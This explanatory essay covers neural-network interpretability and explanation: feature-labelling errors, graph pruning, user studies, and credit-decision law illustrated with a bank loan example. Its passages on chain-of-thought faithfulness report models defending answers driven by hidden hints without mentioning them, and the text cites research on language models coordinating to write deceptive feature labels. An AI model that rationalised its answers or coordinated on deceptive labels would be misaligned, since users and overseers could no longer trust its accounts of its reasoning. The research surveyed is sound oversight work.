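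Testing features one at a time can still miss descriptions that fail to distinguish similar features. Kim and colleagues show two features in Gemma-2 9B that both respond to tokens beginning with "sta". That description might score well for each feature, but a reader could not use it to predict which one will be active on "station". In their system, people therefore compare similar features before judging any descriptions.

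The problem is worse when explaining a single prediction, because a feature may be only weakly active on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and one of the features in their "Michael Jordan" group responds more strongly to the word "synergy". A label based on its strongest examples would be "synergy", which is accurate but misleading on this prompt. They had to look at the prompt itself to give the feature a suitable role, so a dictionary of ready-made labels would not have been enough.

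### Mistakes in labels for addition

Ameisen and colleagues labeled features mostly by hand and generally found their own labels more reliable than automatic ones. For addition, they could check labels more thoroughly than usual by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting exactly when each feature was active.

The plots showed that they had made many mistakes when judging from text examples alone. One feature responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, but they had labeled it a detector of sums ending in 5, because numbers ending in 5 came next in the texts. Both labels predict activity on 36 + 59, but only the mistaken one predicts it on 32 + 43. Of the 10,000 problems, 1,000 have a sum ending in 5, and at most 200 of those combine a 6 with a 9, so the mistaken label would wrongly predict activity on at least 800 problems.

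It would also lead a reader to think the model computed the last digit earlier than it did, because "6 plus 9" is an intermediate step towards the result, "ends in 5".

The researchers also had trouble separating features that estimate a sum at different scales. Some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs, but they could not tell from the text examples whether this was true or whether those inputs were common in the data. Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be worse in areas such as refusals, where dozens of features differ slightly and no one can list every case. They consider overly coarse human labels a major source of error. Coverage scores do not detect this error, because a feature with a wrong label still counts as explained.

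### People's ratings of concept names

Guide Labs tested the names in Steerling-8B's concept library on people. A language model had named the concepts, and Madsen and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that it had given fluent names to meaningless groups of tags. They chose 100 concepts from different subject areas. For each, they listed the words most characteristic of the passages labelled with that concept, ranked by

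lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "striker" is 20 times as common in passages labelled "football" as in the whole corpus, its lift for "football" is 20.

In the first phase, nine annotators saw only these word lists. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly its words formed one recognisable concept. They gave a 4 or 5 in 55% of the 303 responses, a 3 in 27%, and a 1 or 2 in 17%. The annotators agreed only moderately. For about half of the concepts, they were unanimous on whether the list was coherent.

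In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts. They did not know where the names came from, and none of them rated a name they had written. Each set of names included two distractors taken from other concepts.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| Distractor: concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
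| Distractor: concept from a nearby subject | 2.08 |

The language model's names scored 0.22 points higher than the human names for the least coherent word lists and more than 0.5 points higher for the others. Madsen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was naming real patterns, since its lead should have been about the same for all the lists if it had produced plausible names regardless of the evidence.

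The comparison somewhat favours the language model, which was given 50 to 100 tags to name each group, while the annotators had only the word list. So the study doesn't show that language models write better labels than people given the same evidence. This may partly explain why Anthropic's researchers, who could inspect a feature's texts, outputs and connections, preferred their own labels.

A more serious limit is that the word lists came from the corpus. The list for "football" depends on which passages a separate program had given that label, not on when the trained model's "football" concept is active. The name could fit its list perfectly even if the concept in Steerling-8B responded to something else, or also carried information beyond its label through concept leakage. To check the labels in an explanation, annotators would need texts on which the model's own "football" activation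 was high, low and zero. The study supports the names in the library, but it doesn't establish whether they accurately describe the model's components.

### Pruning a graph to a readable size

Accurate labels are of little use if there are thousands of them, so Ameisen and colleagues prune an attribution graph before anyone reads it. They add up each node's influence on the output along all paths, then keep the most influential nodes until these account for a chosen share of the total. If four nodes have shares of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a threshold of 80% keeps the first two. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

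These are the full figures for the earlier acronym graph, where the prompt is "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" and the answer is "SG". The completeness score treats removed nodes as error nodes.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first nodes add the most to completeness. Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises it by about 0.004 per added node, but going from 137 to 236 raises it by only about 0.0004 per node. This prompt has only six words, and graphs grow with the length of the prompt. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

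A longer account is also more likely to contain a wrong label. If each label had a 90% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the chance that every label was right would be 59% for five labels and only 6% for 27. But a wrong label on a minor node may do no harm, and Ameisen and colleagues found that even imperfect labels let them see a good deal of structure.

Readability depends on the number of steps as well as the number of nodes. In one graph for an analogy about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The shorter paths are easier to follow, but as with Copenhagen and Denmark, they may leave out steps that the model takes.

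### Grouping features by hand

Ameisen and colleagues reduce 55 nodes to a diagram with perhaps ten boxes by grouping features that play a similar role on the prompt. They may group features that are active in similar texts, promote similar tokens or have similar connections. Ideally, the features in a group reinforce one another and push later features in the same direction. The researchers tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed.

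Feature splitting is one reason grouping is necessary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature was active on only some, and the features in larger transcoders were even narrower. The box labelled "say 'during'" in a diagram therefore contains different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two diagrams describe the same mechanism.

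The arrow between two boxes is an average over the features inside. Suppose a box contains two equally weighted features, one that gets 60% of its input from an earlier box and one that gets none. The diagram shows an arrow of 30%, which is true of neither feature. The arrow understates the connection if only the first feature affects the answer, and shows a connection that plays no part if only the second does.

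Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping takes a lot of work and probably loses information. They did not measure how much information it loses, so the completeness scores in the table do not apply to the finished diagrams. They also left readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

### Whether readers learn anything about the model

A direct way to test an explanation is to show it to people and ask them to predict what the model will do on a changed prompt, or to correct one of the model's errors. Researchers could then compare their results with those of people who saw only the model's prompts and answers. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) cites a 2022 paper by Colin and colleagues, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, whose title expresses this standard.

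LIME helped people choose between classifiers, but it explains predictions only in terms of inputs. Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict the model's mistakes, but they had built the model themselves, so we can't infer much about whether other readers could do the same.

Eidt and Feldhus tested less experienced readers: 18 computer science students, most of them with little or moderate experience of language models. The students used ELIA, a web application that analyses the language model OLMo-2 7B. Its three pages show a heat map of input attributions, a comparison of the prompt with known types of task, and a circuit of transcoder features. A second language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, labels the features and writes an explanation of each display.

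The students spent about an hour with the system and answered three multiple-choice questions per page. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and concluded that the system reduced barriers to understanding. The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Scores were so high that the questions could hardly have revealed a difference between the groups, and 18 people are too few to rule one out. Eidt and Feldhus also report no comparison with a version without the written explanations, which could have shown whether the explanations helped.

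In the interviews, students often described feeling overwhelmed by displays that showed too much at once, such as the main circuit graph. They preferred exploring one small part of the circuit at a time, and they often relied on the person running the session for context. Short explanations aren't necessarily clear, though, since the heat map, a much simpler display, received the lowest rating for ease of use.

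ELIA did not test whether participants could predict OLMo-2's answers or correct its errors. Someone can answer questions about a diagram correctly even if the diagram misrepresents the model. The study therefore shows that students can learn to read a simplified account of a circuit, but not that the account helps them predict what the model will do.

### Letting machines do the reading

People may not need to read the full account. Ameisen and colleagues suggest in passing that it may one day be enough for features to be interpretable to AI systems. A language model could go through all 236 nodes and predict what will happen when each one is removed, and researchers could check its predictions against the network. If the predictions were usually right, that would be a reason to trust the account, even if no person had read it. This might be enough for someone who wants to find and repair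 a fault, but someone who wants to examine the reasons behind a decision personally would still depend on the machine's summary.

The summary would need its own tests of faithfulness. ELIA's automatic check splits its written explanations into separate claims, and it approved 45 of 46 claims about the circuit overviews. The check compares the text with the graph, so it cannot find errors in the graph. Some approvals are even weaker evidence. For example, the check accepted a claim that the early layers encode the basic elements of the text because the claim agreed with a "well-established general principle", which is not evidence about the prompt in question. Qwen both wrote and checked claims of this sort, so the check was not independent.

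Kim and colleagues warn about using language models to both write and judge labels, citing research showing that these models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels. As a partial remedy, they get descriptions of each feature from three different models and measure how closely the descriptions agree. If each model gives one phrase, the score is 1 when all three phrases match in meaning, 1/3 when only two match, and 0 when none do. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct.

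Kim and colleagues therefore bring experts back to judge a small number of features. A classifier extends their judgements to the rest, and the experts review cases where several classifiers disagree. In a case study, three experts used this system to assess all 16,384 features. Most features still get a verdict that no person has checked.

An explanation could also start with a few boxes, each standing for a group of features, and let the reader open one only when its contents matter, much as programmers use a function without reading its code. ELIA's users preferred small parts of a circuit, which suggests that this would be easier to read. Hiding a box's contents is safe only if the box behaves as a unit. For example, if three features in a box contribute 3, 2 and 1 to the next step, a researcher could change them to 2, 2 and 2, which keeps the total at 6, and run the network. If later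 steps and the answer stay the same, the reader loses little by treating the box as one thing. Otherwise, the differences inside the box matter to the prediction, and the summary has to show them.

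## When an explanation counts as a justification

Someone whose loan application fails usually wants to know whether the refusal was right, and an accurate list of the network components behind it can't settle that alone. An explanation identifies what caused the output, whereas a justification gives good grounds for it, which depend on facts and rules outside the network. People can mistake a rationalisation for either one, because it is an account given afterwards that sounds like a good reason but played no part in the decision.

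### A fully explained refusal

Suppose a bank's network approves a loan when its score is zero or higher. For one unsuccessful applicant, an explanation names every component that contributed to the score:

| Component | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Income | +1.2 |
| Repayment record | +0.8 |
| Existing debt | −0.9 |
| Postcode associated with ethnicity | −1.5 |
| Remainder | 0 |
| Score | −0.4 |

An auditor sets the postcode component to zero, and the score rises to 1.1, as the table predicts. If the labels are also accurate, the table fully explains the refusal, since the bank would have approved the loan without the postcode component. Anyone who thinks lenders should not penalise people for living in a minority neighbourhood will conclude that the refusal was unjustified. That conclusion depends on a moral or legal rule as well as the table, and tracing the network's computation cannot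 show whether the rule is right.

There may still have been a good reason to refuse the applicant. Perhaps she could not have afforded the repayments because of a debt the bank didn't know about. Refusing her would then be the right outcome, but the debt would not explain the bank's decision. If the bank writes to her that her income was too low, the letter is a rationalisation, because her income raised her score.

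The bank might object that the component really measures how often people in an area default on loans. If default rates and ethnic make-up are correlated in the training data, both labels will predict the component's activations about equally well, though the ethnic label suggests discrimination and the default label suggests ordinary caution. The auditor could compare postcodes with the same default rate but different ethnic make-up. If the component responds only to the default rate, the bank's label is better, but the bank would still have to defend penalising a reliable borrower for her neighbours' defaults.

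### Reasons that the model writes

Language models can generate reasons for their answers in plain language, often as a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer. This text is far easier to read than an attribution graph, but it is also output from the same network, and it isn't guaranteed to describe the components that produced the answer.

Turpin and colleagues showed the problem in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they gave models a few solved multiple-choice questions, with the options ordered so that the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A on a new question and defended it with arguments that did not mention the pattern.

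In 2025, Chen and colleagues adapted this idea for models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that favours one option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs.

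| Study | Model | Acknowledged the hint that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

The newer results are better, but the figures depend on how researchers decide whether a model has acknowledged a hint. Three automatic methods gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same 10,276 cases. The rate also varied with the type of hint. It was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that appealed to consistency, and much higher for others. Young found words that acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement. Final answers are also shorter, which could explain some of the gap, but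 a loan applicant would probably receive only the final answer.

Similar failures occur without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models rationalise answers to ordinary questions after the fact, and that reasoning models do so less than others. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searches for hidden biases in hiring, university admissions and loan approval, using 2,500 synthetic applications for the loan task. It reports a bias when a concept has a statistically significant effect on a model's decisions but the model's reasoning does not mention it. A network like the bank's would fail this test if its reasoning mentioned income and debt but not the postcode.

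An omission does not make the rest of the text false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint given in the prompt. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judges models' explanations by whether they help an observer predict the models' answers to related questions, and argues that the explanations do help.

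*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change, then checked whether it did. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This is good evidence that larger models can predict some of their own behaviour, but not that they can identify the reason for a particular answer. In the bank example, a model could correctly propose a higher income, since raising the income contribution from 1.2 to 1.7 would bring the score to 0.1 and the bank would approve the loan. But the applicant would learn nothing about the postcode.

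### What the law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice considered how much a company has to explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight, but the information it provided suggested that she was creditworthy. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should also receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value.

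The Austrian court asked, in effect, whether CK could demand an exhaustive explanation. The EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form, which neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would provide. The company could not use the system's complexity as an excuse. If it claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much CK could see.

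The explanation must be faithful, because it has to describe what was "actually applied", and it must be concise, which rules out a full printout. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Under that suggestion alone, the bank could mention only income. But the Court also required the explanation to make clear which personal data the decision used, so the bank should have to disclose the postcode.

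Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people affected by certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses the system must provide these explanations. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's general start date as 2 August 2026. Article 86 is not among the exceptions, so it now applies.

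Article 86 may not yet help many loan applicants. The rules that classify credit-scoring systems as high-risk only start on 2 December 2027, so a lender could argue that the article doesn't cover these systems until then. Under the amended law, systems already in use before that date are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

The American rule, Regulation B, is more specific. It requires a lender to disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit a principal one. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, but must give the real reason, such as "age of automobile", even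 if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The rule therefore requires lenders to explain a refusal and leaves its justification to other laws.

The CFPB allows lenders to select the reasons in more than one way. They can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. These invented scores show how the choice can matter:

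| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 14 | 26 |

Compared with the average for people who just passed, the applicant is 10 points behind on income and 4 behind on residence. Compared with the average for everyone, she is 12 points behind on income and 16 behind on residence. The main reason therefore changes from income to residence depending on which average is the baseline, even though the scoring system is a simple sum that anyone could read.

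The CFPB used to warn lenders explicitly about complex algorithms. Its archived page *Innovation spotlight* says that lenders may not use technology for which they cannot give accurate reasons, and refers to a 2022 circular. The CFPB withdrew that circular in May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but the commentary still requires accurate reasons.

A letter that gave "postcode" as the reason for refusing credit could comply with Regulation B's notice rule and still reveal a breach of a discrimination law. Such a breach has become harder to establish under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, under a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, the Act does not cover disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group. A lawsuit seeks to overturn the rule. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*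 advises lenders to keep checking for proxy discrimination, such as using postcodes to stand in for ethnicity, and notes that the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still cover disparate impact. The same explanation could therefore be given for both lawful and unlawful refusals.

None of these laws requires a complete explanation. They require principal reasons, main elements or principles, which a lender can usually state in terms of inputs without naming any internal component. But a lender may need a fuller account than the applicant receives, because it cannot know which four factors mattered most without measuring the others.

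### Rudin's case for simpler models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, would avoid the problem by using interpretable models. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) first considers explanations that use a second, simpler model to stand in for the original. If the simpler model always agreed with the original, the original would be unnecessary. But if it disagrees in 10% of cases, some people receive a wrong explanation and cannot tell that theirs is wrong. The disguised classifiers that fooled LIME and SHAP exploited this kind of mismatch.

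Rudin also argues that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones on data with meaningful columns, such as criminal records or credit histories. In one of her examples, a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can use more than 100 inputs.

Her first argument is weaker against explanations built from a network's own components, because they do not rely on a stand-in for the network. It does apply to attribution graphs, because their transcoders imitate the original MLPs.

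The second argument depends on the task. A list of three rules cannot write an essay or answer open-ended questions, so someone who needs a language model cannot follow Rudin's advice directly. But a bank that predicts defaults from a dozen columns of data can follow it. If a simple model predicts equally well, the bank has little reason to use a network and then try to explain it.

A simple model can still make unjustified decisions. The rule "refuse anyone from these postcodes" is readable and just as discriminatory as the network. Rudin's three-rule list uses sex, which many people would consider an unfair reason to keep someone in jail. Readability does let people object before anyone uses the model.

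### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Part of Rudin's case for simple models is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. But this abundance also makes the reasons for a decision look arbitrary. Suppose a bank can choose between two networks that score applicants by their years at the same address, a, and their years in the same job, j:

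Network C: score = a − 2

Network D: score = j − 2

In the bank's records, nearly everyone changed address and job at the same time, so the two networks are almost equally accurate. Both give −1 to an applicant who has spent one year at her address and one year in her job, and both refuse her. Network C refuses her because of her address and network D because of her job. Rival explanations can fit a single network, but here each explanation is the only sensible one for its own network. If she stays at her address for another two years but changes jobs, network C will approve her and network D will not. Which network the bank chooses may depend on the random numbers used to start training.

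The networks can also differ in the decision itself. Someone with three years at an address and one year in a job gets +1 from network C and −1 from network D. Two models that are each 90% accurate can give different decisions for as many as 20% of applicants, if they are wrong about different people.

"Short time at address" remains the correct explanation of network C's refusal because it caused the refusal, even though the network came to use it by an accident of training. But it is a weaker justification, because the bank can hardly insist that a short time at her address makes the applicant a bad risk when an equally accurate network ignores it. Similarly, if the bank defends its postcode component as necessary for accuracy, applicants can rebut this by pointing to an equally accurate network without that component.

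The bank could train many networks, use their decision when nearly all agree, and leave the other cases to a person. This would make the decisions less arbitrary but would not settle the reasons for them. Networks C and D, for example, both refuse the applicant with one year at her address and one in her job, but for different reasons. If the bank averaged their scores instead, the combined score would be (a + j)/2 − 2. Her address and her job would then both count against her, and the bank could truthfully give both reasons. The laws on explanation require neither method, because they concern only the system the lender used.

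### People cannot give complete reasons either

A loan officer couldn't list every influence on a decision, and might name the wrong ones. In a 1977 experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings arranged in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. The explanations from the language models that kept choosing option A similarly left out what had influenced the choice.

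This comparison is a fair reply to anyone who would forbid using a network until someone can account for all of its components, because we let people make important decisions without any such account. When a person decides on a loan, the CFPB requires the reasons given to relate to the factors the person actually reviewed, and it requires roughly the same of a scoring system.

A bank that blames income for a refusal when the postcode was decisive has misled the applicant, whether an officer or a network made the decision. The bank should also check that the reason it gives is true. If it uses a network, it can run the network again on 10,000 old applications, changing only the postcodes, and count how many decisions change. This test would not work on an officer, who would remember the files and might decide differently on another day.

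A biased network used by every branch also affects more people than one biased officer, because it applies the same penalty to every applicant from the postcode, not just those the officer sees. The officer can also answer for the decision, by defending the reason to a manager or applying it to the next case. The managers who chose the network have to answer for its decisions, and they can't defend or remove the postcode component if nobody has told them it is there.
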